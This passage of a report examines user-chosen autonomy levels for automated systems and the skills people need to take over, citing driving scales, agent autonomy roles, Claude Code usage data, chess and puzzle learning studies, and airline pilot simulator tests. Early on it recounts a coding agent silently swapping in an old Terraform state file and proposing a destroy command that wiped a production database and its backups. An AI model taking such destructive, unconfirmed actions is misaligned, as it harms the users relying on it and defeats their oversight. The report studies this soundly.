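# User-Chosen Autonomy Levels and the Skills People Need to Take Over

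## What autonomy levels are and what a person needs in order to take over

An autonomy level is how much of a task a system does without a person deciding or acting. Many automated systems let users set this level. A pilot decides how much of the flying to hand to the autopilot, and a programmer decides how often a coding agent (an AI program that writes code and runs commands) has to stop and ask. The same people usually have to notice when the system goes wrong and resume the work themselves. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this a takeover. It requires skill and attention, and both can weaken while the machine does the work.

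In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, a software engineer who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, had to take over from a coding agent. He gave an hour-by-hour account, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written configuration. Terraform records what already exists in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated all of the existing infrastructure as missing, and the agent began to create duplicates. Grigorev saw an implausibly long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. While the cleanup ran, he fetched the old files. The agent then unpacked his archive and, without Grigorev noticing,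 swapped in the old state file, which described the live course platform. When the agent proposed finishing the cleanup with a single Terraform command that deletes everything on record, this looked logical to him and he let it run.

The command erased the platform, its automatic backups, and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev found out when he checked the platform and it was down. The repair took about 24 hours and depended on Amazon's support staff, who found a copy that he could not see from his own account.

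The programmer knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so he did not lack the relevant skill. He concluded that he had treated planning, applying and destroying as things he could delegate. That was a choice about the autonomy level. Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that Claude Code has settings for when and how often the agent checks back with its user, and that some programmers prefer fewer checks to save time.

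### Two scales of autonomy

The standard scale for cars comes from SAE, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2 the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at all times. A handout from PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign on automated vehicles, reproduces SAE wording that says the person is still driving, even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must be available to take over on request, which may happen when the conditions the feature needs no longer hold. In rare cases, the driver may have to take over without a request; Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* mentions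 mechanical failures. For a takeover, then, the main difference between the two levels is that the driver always has to notice the problem at Level 2, but only rarely at Level 3.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role instead of the agent's abilities. It uses the same example at each level, a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent's model and tools stay the same, and only the division of work between user and agent changes.

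- The operator plans the job and does most of it, with on-demand help. The user searches, reads, chooses datasets and writes the analysis, and can call up a summary or a code completion along the way. Nearly every skill in the task stays in use.
- The collaborator shares both planning and execution with the agent. In the example the agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. The user keeps practising whatever they kept, and gets some practice in delegating. Summarising reports drops out.
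- The consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and works over long stretches. There may be no way to take control or edit the output directly, only to pause the agent and ask for changes. The user still practises judging plans and sources, but hardly ever carries anything out.
- The approver hears from the agent only when something blocks it: a missing password, a failure it cannot get past, a consequential action that needs a signature. The agent picks the dataset and the report format, and the user confirms the format. What remains in practice is saying yes or no to isolated steps.
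- The observer can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. At most, this exercises the reading of logs.

Feng and colleagues discuss skill learning only for the first two roles. They recommend the operator's role for people who are developing or honing a skill, and suggest that a collaborating agent could leave some tasks to its user for the same reason. Any claim about which skills the other three roles keep in practice is an inference from what the user does in them, though a fairly safe one.

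A role also limits what the user can do without guaranteeing that the user does it. Grigorev could have stopped his agent at any point, and did so once. Later that evening he was an observer in all but name. Level 2 driving builds the same gap into the job, since the driver has little more to do than an observer and carries the full responsibility of an operator. (The numbers on the two scales do not match: Level 2 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues is the collaborator.)

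### Who sets the level

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple task. But developers often leave the final choice of level open, and aviation research has terms for who makes it. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes static, adaptable and adaptive automation. Static automation keeps a fixed division of work. With adaptable automation, or user-chosen autonomy, the pilot raises or lowers the level to suit the workload or the phase of flight. With adaptive automation, or system-set autonomy, the machine changes the level based on measurements such as heart activity, brain activity or eye movements, or on facts about the mission. It might take on more work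 when the pilot is overloaded and hand some back when the pilot has too little to do.

The boundary between static and adaptable automation is not always clear. Vogl and colleagues call the autopilot static because it works at a set level once the pilot has switched it on. *What to Automate* (2013) calls it adaptable because the pilot can adjust the level at any time. The second usage fits this report better because the report is about levels that the user chooses.

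Choosing an autonomy level is one more task, and Vogl and colleagues point out that it falls on pilots who may already have too much to do. A system that sets the level itself spares them that task but has to estimate their state correctly. People who choose their own level also determine how much practice they get, and someone who wants to finish a job tonight has little reason to think about that.

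### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has four steps: notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, and act. Each one draws on something different.

Noticing an error takes attention and an idea of what normal looks like. Grigorev caught the first error because he knew the infrastructure already existed, so a long list of new resources made no sense. Someone who did not know this could have watched the same screen and seen nothing odd. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that supervisors without skill would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

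To diagnose a problem, a person needs both long-term knowledge of how the process behaves and a running picture of its current state. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew this distinction in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Grigorev had the long-term knowledge but lacked the running picture, because he did not know which state file was in place. That picture takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

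Deciding means choosing a response, often without a procedure to follow, so the person must understand the process well enough to invent a strategy and foresee its effects. Acting takes practised skill. In a plant or a cockpit, that includes manual control. Bainbridge described how experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with as few actions as possible, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. In programming, acting means knowing the commands and being able to work without the agent.

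The time available to take over varies widely. A driver may have seconds for all four steps. Grigorev had a day, but the deletion had already happened, so taking over meant repairing the damage. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

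Researchers call a supervisor "out of the loop" when they are no longer aware of what the system is doing or why, and are therefore slow to detect and correct failures. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, traced the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. They found that some later authors used it to mean that the person no longer physically controls the vehicle, and others to mean that the person no longer monitors it. They therefore added a middle position, "on the loop", for someone who monitors without physical control, as a Level 2 driver should. They also warned against confusing the state with its consequences, and wrote that the common claim that automation makes drivers slower to intervene still lacked concrete evidence. In aircraft control experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, however, people outside the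 manual control loop did detect changes more slowly and recover less well.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper is the usual starting point for the worry that automation undermines its own supervisors. Its core has three premises.

1. The machine takes the routine work. Designers automate what they can specify, and the operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", together with the job of monitoring the rest.
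2. The person keeps the rare, hard cases. An operator has to step in when something is probably wrong with the process and ordinary actions will not fix it. At that moment the operator needs to be more skilled than average, and less loaded.
3. The routine work was what kept the person able to handle those cases. Manual skills decay without use, people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build up the running picture by being in control.

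Automation therefore leaves people with a job that only someone in continuous control could do well. Better automation makes the problem worse, because operators get little practice when the machine seldom fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

The argument depends most on the third premise, and the paper gives less evidence for it than one might expect. The manual-control studies it cites compare experienced operators with beginners but do not follow the same operator through years without practice. Bainbridge asserts that the skills deteriorate, which is plausible, but does not say how fast, or whether the skills of steering a process and diagnosing one deteriorate equally. The premise also assumes that routine work exercises the skills needed in an emergency, which may not be true in some jobs.

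Bainbridge also set limits on the argument. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, a machine can do it and nobody has to take over. If alarms go off all day, operators get plenty of experience dealing with them.

User-chosen autonomy changes the first premise, because Bainbridge was writing about designers who divide up the work in advance. A user who sets the level can hand over the hard parts as well, or deliberately keep some routine work. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift when no managers were present.

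Monitoring would be difficult even if people's skills never faded. Companies install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how the operator can tell which of the machine's decisions to accept. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the arguments about fading skills and monitoring to AI agents, whose users must pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. It is a position paper, so its summary claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" depends on the strength of other people's studies.

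### Four different failures

People who write about these problems often run several of them together. At least four are worth keeping apart.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had because a machine now does the work that exercised it. In impaired skill formation, the person never acquires the skill, for the same reason. The two can look identical in an emergency. Bainbridge already recognized the difference, noting that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

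A person whose skills are intact can still fail to pay attention. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source of information where little happens for more than about half an hour. Another lapse of attention is automation complacency, which means checking a system less than its real error rate warrants, usually because it has worked well so far.

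Routine approval without checking is a different problem. The system prompts the person at the right moment, and the person responds without judging what they are approving. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping and list it as an open problem for the approver's role. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" in users who face one approval prompt (a request to allow or refuse a single action) after another. Plants had a version of this problem long before AI agents. Managers made operators keep a written log so that they would watch a steady process, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

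Grigorev's case illustrates the last two. He did not notice the agent replacing the state file, although he had just pointed it to the archive, and he accepted the destructive command because the agent's stated reason sounded right.

A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another, and can make it worse. Regular manual practice should help prevent deskilling, but even a well-practiced expert cannot monitor a quiet display attentively for hours. An alarm draws attention back to the display, but is of little use to someone who never learned to read it. A refresher course is meant for people who have already learned the skill, so a beginner has to do the work first. Bainbridge doubted that people would understand or remember much classroom theory without practical exercises alongside it.

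More approval prompts should keep an inattentive user involved, but their number is part of the reason users approve without checking. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue but leave the user with even less contact with the work. Checking everything can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cited a study in which operators did worse with computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

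After the accident, Grigorev put deletion protection on his infrastructure and kept backups that Terraform does not manage. He also lowered the autonomy level. The agent may no longer execute Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan and runs every destructive action himself. The protection and backups work even when nobody is paying attention, but the manual review only helps a user who can read a Terraform plan.

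## How people set the level when the choice is theirs

Grigorev lowered his agent's autonomy level after losing a database, but most people choose a level without having had an accident. In laboratory studies with simulated process plants, participants settled on a middle level and mostly stayed there. Users of Claude Code, by contrast, have given the agent more autonomy as they gained experience with it.

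### A preferred level, seldom changed

*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments in which 154 people ran a computer simulation of a complex work environment and could choose among up to six levels of automation. About 95% of them had one clearly preferred level, which they used more than half the time. They strongly preferred intermediate levels to those near either end of the scale. Most people rarely switched levels, and when they did, they usually moved by a small step.

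A companion experiment varied how reliable the machine was. Forty people trained for three hours on a process-control simulation with six levels. During training, the system was fully reliable for some of them and reliable only half of the time for others. They then worked for two and a half hours with a system that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Most still did not switch levels often, and a majority chose a level that relieved them of most tasks but left the decisions to them. Their training history had little effect on their performance or complacency. The reliability of the system they used afterward mattered more. The unreliable system lowered their performance and self-confidence, and complacency occurred with the reliable one.

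The preferred level varied a lot from person to person, which is an argument for letting users choose. Sticking with one level is not necessarily a mistake, since a middle level may have suited these simulations. But the usual case for user-chosen autonomy assumes that people adjust the level as the work changes, and few of these operators adjusted it much. If people pick a level once and leave it, the level they chose for routine work still applies when something goes wrong. Something like this happened to Grigorev, who gave the agent as much freedom to delete servers as he had given it to create them.

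### More autonomy with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each action. Users could turn on full auto-approval instead and let the agent run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

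Auto-approval rose partly because, as Anthropic notes, the default put every newcomer at the cautious end of the scale, so anyone who wanted a different setting could only move towards more autonomy. A selection effect may also have contributed. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published in mid-February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily probably differed from the typical newcomer from the start.

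Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, run without an approval prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad: 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. About 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

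Anthropic published these numbers to support changing the product's default setting, so it had a reason to stress how little users care for the prompts. The numbers also measure different things from the February figures, so the two sets don't form a single trend.

A dataset from outside the company points in a similar direction. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions are from Claude Code. In February 2026, the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code (the code developers saved to their projects) in under 20% of sessions. Within eight months, that share had passed 50%. However, this measures only who wrote the code, and a developer can let an agent write everything while still approving each edit.

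It is unclear why programmers drifted towards more autonomy while the laboratory operators stayed in the middle. The programmers worked for months rather than hours, so they had more time to drift. They also had their own work to finish, and every approval prompt delayed it. The controls may matter too. Clicking "don't ask again" is a small change, like the ones the operators made, but it lasts, and in ordinary use people have little reason to undo it. A few dozen such clicks could raise the level of autonomy a long way without the user ever deciding to raise it that far.

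### Lost vigilance or another way of supervising

Anthropic interprets its February figures as evidence that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, their higher interruption rate is a sign that they are still supervising.

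The later data give some support for this. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans an agent presents. So people who approve almost every command still object to decisions they consider worth making. The operators in the reliability experiment similarly gave up most of the tasks and kept the decisions.

The interruption rate is weaker evidence. Once users turn off approval prompts, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat even if people paid no more attention than before. Suppose, as an extreme case, that users interrupted only in auto-approved sessions, and always at the same rate. If the share of such sessions doubled from 20% to 40%, interruptions would double from 5% to 10%, which is close to the observed 9%. The real pattern is surely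 less extreme, but the example shows that interruptions could rise this much without users becoming more watchful. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 that Anthropic had Claude classify, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. A rise or fall in interruptions is also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic took this fall as a good sign, although it also took more frequent interruptions by its experienced customers as a good sign. Both interpretations could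 be right, but then people cannot judge how good the supervision is from the number of interventions.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users do not intervene. This does not settle the matter either, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and many turns may need no intervention.

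In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted only 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. They pushed back about as often whether the agent wrote all of the code, some of it or none.

Even with that much pushback, the code was less secure when the agent wrote virtually all of it. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 committed lines in that case, compared with 0.15 when developer and agent shared the writing and 0.12 when the developer wrote it all. A likely reason is that people complain about problems they can see, and a security hole usually has no symptom, while a broken button is visible even to someone who hasn't read the code. The developers chose how to work, so differences between projects or people could also explain some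 of the gap. Users kept more of the agent's output when it wrote virtually everything (65%, compared with 56% in shared sessions), which Baumann and colleagues say could mean better-targeted output or less scrutiny.

To tell lost vigilance from a new way of supervising, one would need to know how many errors the agent made and what share the user caught at each level of experience. Usage logs contain only the interventions, so an uninterrupted turn looks the same whether the user judged it sound or wasn't watching. The 97% approval rate is also ambiguous, since most commands are harmless and approving them is correct, although in a controlled test that Anthropic describes alongside it, most testers also approved a dangerous command. No log of assisted work records what the user could still do without the agent, which is what matters in a takeover.

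### The chess experiment

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani measured this by giving chess club members a custom training app for 12 weeks and randomly assigning each member to one of two versions. According to Glessmer (2026), *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the study recruited 216 players, roughly half of them aged 18 or under, who had all been training for a year or more. Coaches reminded them to practise. Players received 10 dollars for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to 150 dollars.

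Everyone played training games against a chess engine that adapted to their level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the app alerted the player without revealing the move. After the player moved, the app either confirmed that the move was the best one or showed the one they had missed and explained it. One group could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

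According to the project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, both groups got the same automatic alerts and feedback, and the button was the only difference. Players with the button therefore had more help available, of a stronger kind, and could control when to use it.

After 12 weeks, the players without the button had improved by 64% and those with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained in follow-up tests weeks after training ended, so having to readjust to playing without the button does not fully explain it.

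The damage would have been hard to notice during training, and anyone who judged the two versions by early results would have picked the wrong one. Players with the button did better in the training games at first, and the others needed time to catch up, as Poulidis relates in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*.

Players requested about five moves per game in the first week and about 11 by week 12. Near the end, they were asking for a move every three or four moves. They also played 24% fewer training games than the other group, so they practised less and did less of the thinking when they practised. The loss was concentrated in requests on positions that were hard for the player but within reach. Asking for help with trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. Because the players decided when to ask, this breakdown is less reliable than the comparison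 between the two randomly assigned groups, but it is consistent with the idea that people learn by working at the edge of their ability.

The players knew that relying on the button would not prepare them to play without it. One told the researchers that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many said that pressing the button made training feel less rewarding. When asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the button group chose no tips at all, the most common answer. Glessmer takes this as a wish to remove the temptation. That seems plausible, though some may have found training with tips less fun.

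Beginners and strong players both overused the button. The researchers measured motivation by how many hours a week players had spent on chess before the study. Greater motivation reduced the loss in learning, but even the most motivated players learned less with the button than without it.

This result shows impaired skill formation rather than deskilling, because both groups improved. Both also improved more than club members who had not taken part, although that comparison was not randomized. The study cannot separate the effect of choice from the effect of extra help. That would have required a third group that received just as many revealed moves without asking for them. If that group had learned equally little, the cause would be the revealed moves and not the freedom to request them. In most real products, users who can choose the level can also choose more help, so the combined effect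 is the one that matters for those products.

The temptation to use help may also be unusually strong in chess, because the engine's answer is almost always right and the player sees the benefit at once. Glessmer suggests that help might do less harm if it leaves the learner something to work out.

### Why choices drift

Given the surveys, ignorance is unlikely to explain the growing use of the button. *Taking the Easy Way Out*, by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (2026), offers an explanation that does not depend on ignorance. In its model, a junior researcher decides in each period whether to do a task alone or delegate it to an AI, and whether to work on a short project with an immediate payoff or a long one with a larger payoff in the next period. The AI succeeds more often than an unskilled person, but a skilled person always succeeds, and the researcher can become skilled only by working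 unaided.

Access to the AI cannot harm someone with no self-control problem. They will not delegate if doing so would leave them worse off over time, and an unused option does them no harm. This is the standard economic argument for giving people choices, and it applies equally to autonomy levels.

Fudenberg and Levine change one assumption. They suppose that it takes effort to turn down an immediate reward, and that the effort depends on the best immediate reward available, whether or not the person takes it. The payoff from one period's choice is then

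u = r − α(τ − r)² + δr′

Here r is the choice's immediate payoff, r′ is its payoff in the next period, and δ is the weight on the future. τ is the best immediate payoff available, and α measures how hard the person finds it to resist. Adding an AI to the options raises τ, so continuing to work alone takes more self-control, even for someone who never uses the AI.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an unskilled person succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. Success on the short project is worth 1 now, success on the long project comes next period and is worth 2 after discounting, and α is 1. Working alone on the long project then has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Without AI, the best immediate payoff the person forgoes is 0.4, and resisting it subtracts 0.4² = 0.16, which leaves 0.64. With AI available, the forgone payoff rises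 to 0.8 and resisting it subtracts 0.8² = 0.64, so the same work is worth only 0.16.

A person who plans ahead (δ = 0.9) and resists temptation without effort (α = 0) chooses to learn, because working alone and becoming skilled is worth 1.88 per period on average, compared with 1.6 for delegating forever. With α at 1, the person delegates and never becomes skilled, because delegating the long project forever is worth 0.96 and the best unaided path is worth about 0.92. If the AI had not existed, the same person would have learned and been very slightly better off (0.964).

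Fudenberg and Levine call this outcome "blowing off": the researcher continues the long project but lets the AI do the part that would have taught them something. In "discouragement", the researcher gives in to the temptation to drop the long project for a short one that the AI can finish now. In "reversal", the researcher switches to the short project but does it alone, because having the AI at hand makes it too hard to wait for the long project's reward. Reversal doesn't occur if the effort of resisting temptation rises at a constant rate instead of an increasing one.

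In a case they call "encouragement", AI leads a researcher to acquire a skill. Skilled people face bigger immediate rewards, which take more effort to resist, so without AI, staying unskilled can be the better choice. AI adds temptation for unskilled people too, which can make staying unskilled the worse choice. The researcher then learns the skill, but does not end up better off than before the AI arrived.

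Economists often describe such problems as present bias, a tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish their temptation model from present bias, under which an option does not harm a person merely by being available. The chess players' preference for training without tips fits the temptation model quite well, since someone who can ignore a button without effort has no reason to want it gone.

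The model has two relevant gaps. In the model, skill is valuable only because skilled people produce more than the AI does. If the AI outperforms even skilled people, the model gives no reason for anyone to learn, yet someone may still have to take over when the AI fails. The second gap is that the model explains why a person delegates, but not why the same person would delegate more each week, as the chess players did.

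Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest why people's use of AI grows. When an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take less time. Working alone then feels like more effort than it used to, so asking the AI again becomes more attractive, and each request further shortens the time they expect a task to take. People who seldom work alone also lose track of what they are capable of.

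Three randomised experiments included 1,222 people in total. One group solved a series of problems with a sidebar chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
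|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The effect on solving appears in all three experiments after only 10 to 15 minutes of use, but its size is less certain. The first experiment excluded people who could not solve a few early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this filter by asking the chatbot. When a pretest prevented this, the gap in solving shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

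In the AI group of that second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 89% for those who had not used the chatbot. The 89% is well above the control group's 77%, which suggests that these participants differed in ability or determination and that how they used the AI explains only part of the difference in scores.

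Glessmer objects that skipping is weak evidence about persistence when participants earn a flat fee and can finish sooner by not trying. The control group had the same incentive, so this does not explain the difference, but annoyance at losing the AI might. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for that in the second and third experiments by also taking away a sidebar from the control group, but it held only solved examples or general test-taking tips. Losing those is not much like losing an AI that answers everything. The trials show that briefly having easy answers makes people worse at unaided work and probably less willing to do it. They did not test whether the effect builds up, or whether people would ask for more help if the AI stayed. For comparison, Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

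Feedback about the harm of relying on AI also arrives late. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes research that compared changes in students' results after they began using AI with changes among students who had not yet started. Six months after first use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Entrance exam results fell by 18 to 24%, and the full drop took about two years to appear. The start dates were self-reported, and the causal claim assumes that both groups' results would otherwise have changed in the same way. But if the timing is roughly right, people who set their use of AI by its visible results will increase it for a long time before they see a reason to stop.

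Drift is not inevitable, and people differ in how much help they take. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people solved puzzles by working out the order of six objects from clues. They worked alone in the first and last phases. In the 20-minute middle phase, some had no help available, while the rest could make one request per puzzle, which revealed the position of either one object or three. Asking reduced the point for solving the puzzle by a fifth.

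People who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles did worse afterwards than people of similar initial ability who had never asked. They took an average of 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78, and placed 4.2 objects correctly, compared with 5.0. Lighter users did about as well as similar people who had never asked. Since participants chose how often to ask, heavy use may partly have been a result of struggling with the puzzles rather than the cause of learning less.

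Among those who could see three positions, the participants who had started out weaker asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for the stronger participants, and spent less time thinking on their own. They performed worse, but were somewhat more confident afterwards that they had found a strategy. Skill made no such difference among the chess players, perhaps because all of them had trained for at least a year. People who could see only one position still asked for it on 22% of puzzles, and they too ended up slower or less accurate than the group with no help, though that difference was only marginally significant.

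The group that could see three positions did no worse on average afterwards than the group with no help. In the chess experiment, a similar comparison between randomly assigned groups showed a large loss. The puzzle players worked for about an hour, compared with 12 weeks in the chess experiment. They could reveal at most half of a solution before answering, paid for each request and could ask only once per puzzle. Any of these differences could have limited the damage. Wu and colleagues varied only how much each request revealed, so their results do not show whether the price or the limit of one request per puzzle made a difference.

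## Which flying skills airline pilots lose

The chess players and puzzle solvers were still learning, whereas airline pilots learned to fly by hand long ago and have since spent most of their hours supervising automation. Pilots therefore show more directly what happens to a skill after a person stops using it. In simulator tests with the automation off, most could still steer accurately enough, but they did worse at keeping track of where they were and working out what had failed.

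### What pilots hand over, and who decides

An airliner's automation has separate parts, several of which the crew can switch off individually. The autothrottle sets engine power, and the autopilot moves the controls. The flight director calculates which control inputs would keep the aircraft on its path and displays them as bars for the pilot to follow. A pilot who flies by hand with the flight director on moves the controls but doesn't have to work out the inputs. Flying without it, from the basic instruments alone, is called flying on raw data.

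Two other systems take over much of the crew's mental work. Before departure, the crew enters the whole route into the flight management computer as a sequence of waypoints, courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer then calculates distance, time and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from each waypoint to the next. An alerting system detects and identifies failures and recommends what to do.

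Pilots choose among these levels during the flight, but their airline decides how much choice they have. According to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European regulator EASA, some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. *Flightpath Management* (*AC 120-123*, 2022), a circular from the American regulator, the FAA, goes further and encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. It also lists combinations to practise, from switching off only the autothrottle to switching off everything. EASA wants airlines to assess carefully when such practice is suitable.

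Pilots use this freedom much as the process-plant operators did, who seldom moved far from their preferred level. In a NASA study published in 2014, 11 of the 16 Boeing 747 pilots surveyed said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to keep their skills sharp. Only two at least sometimes switched off the flight director too, and none practised navigating without the computer.

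Pilots may also leave the automation on because of how airlines monitor and restrict manual flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Respondents wrote that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear showing up in flight-data monitoring, which airlines use to flag deviations from normal flight. They also wrote that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, and that many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying with passengers aboard. These are managers' opinions about pilots' motives, but the incentive is easy to see, because a pilot who skips the practice avoids having a slightly untidy manual approach on record.

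Pilots may also misjudge how much practice they need. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five manoeuvres fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

The NASA study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), involved seven captains and nine first officers, all paid volunteers. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew for about five hours with a second pilot who carried out instructions but had agreed not to give advice or point out problems.

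The first test covered what the researchers call hand-eye skills, meaning scanning the instruments and moving the controls. Pilots flew a programmed route with full automation, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand on raw data. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course deviation needle reached the end of its scale.

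The pilots mostly stayed within these limits. On arrival, they left the assigned course once in 48 attempts on raw data and never with the flight director. They missed 8% of speed assignments with full automation, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% on raw data, but these differences were not statistically significant. During the landing approach on raw data, one of the 16 pilots lost the sideways guidance beam and two lost the glide slope, the beam that marks the correct descent. The pilots recognised these deviations quickly and broke off the approach.

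The one clear exception was the missed approach, the busy climb after a pilot abandons a landing, where pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments on raw data, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. (These figures are from the paper's table; a sentence in its text reverses the two conditions.) Casner and colleagues describe the hand-eye skills as rusty but largely intact. That seems fair, although a test of 16 people could easily miss a moderate decline.

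For the navigation test, the researchers took away the flight management computer. Pilots had to use radio beacons instead, which meant following the flight's progress and resetting the equipment at each waypoint. Operating the old equipment was not the problem, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 found their way to it. The trouble came afterwards:

- Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.
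- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, and went on to pass two nautical miles or more to the side of the point where they should have abandoned the landing. Three others announced that point at least three miles too early or too late.
- Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.
- Six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without the computer has to "build that picture, rely on it, and update it". Bainbridge thought operators acquire a similar running picture by being in control.

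The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for three instrument failures, then introduced those failures. In two of them, only the instrument in front of the pilot was wrong, and the cockpit had a correct one elsewhere. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

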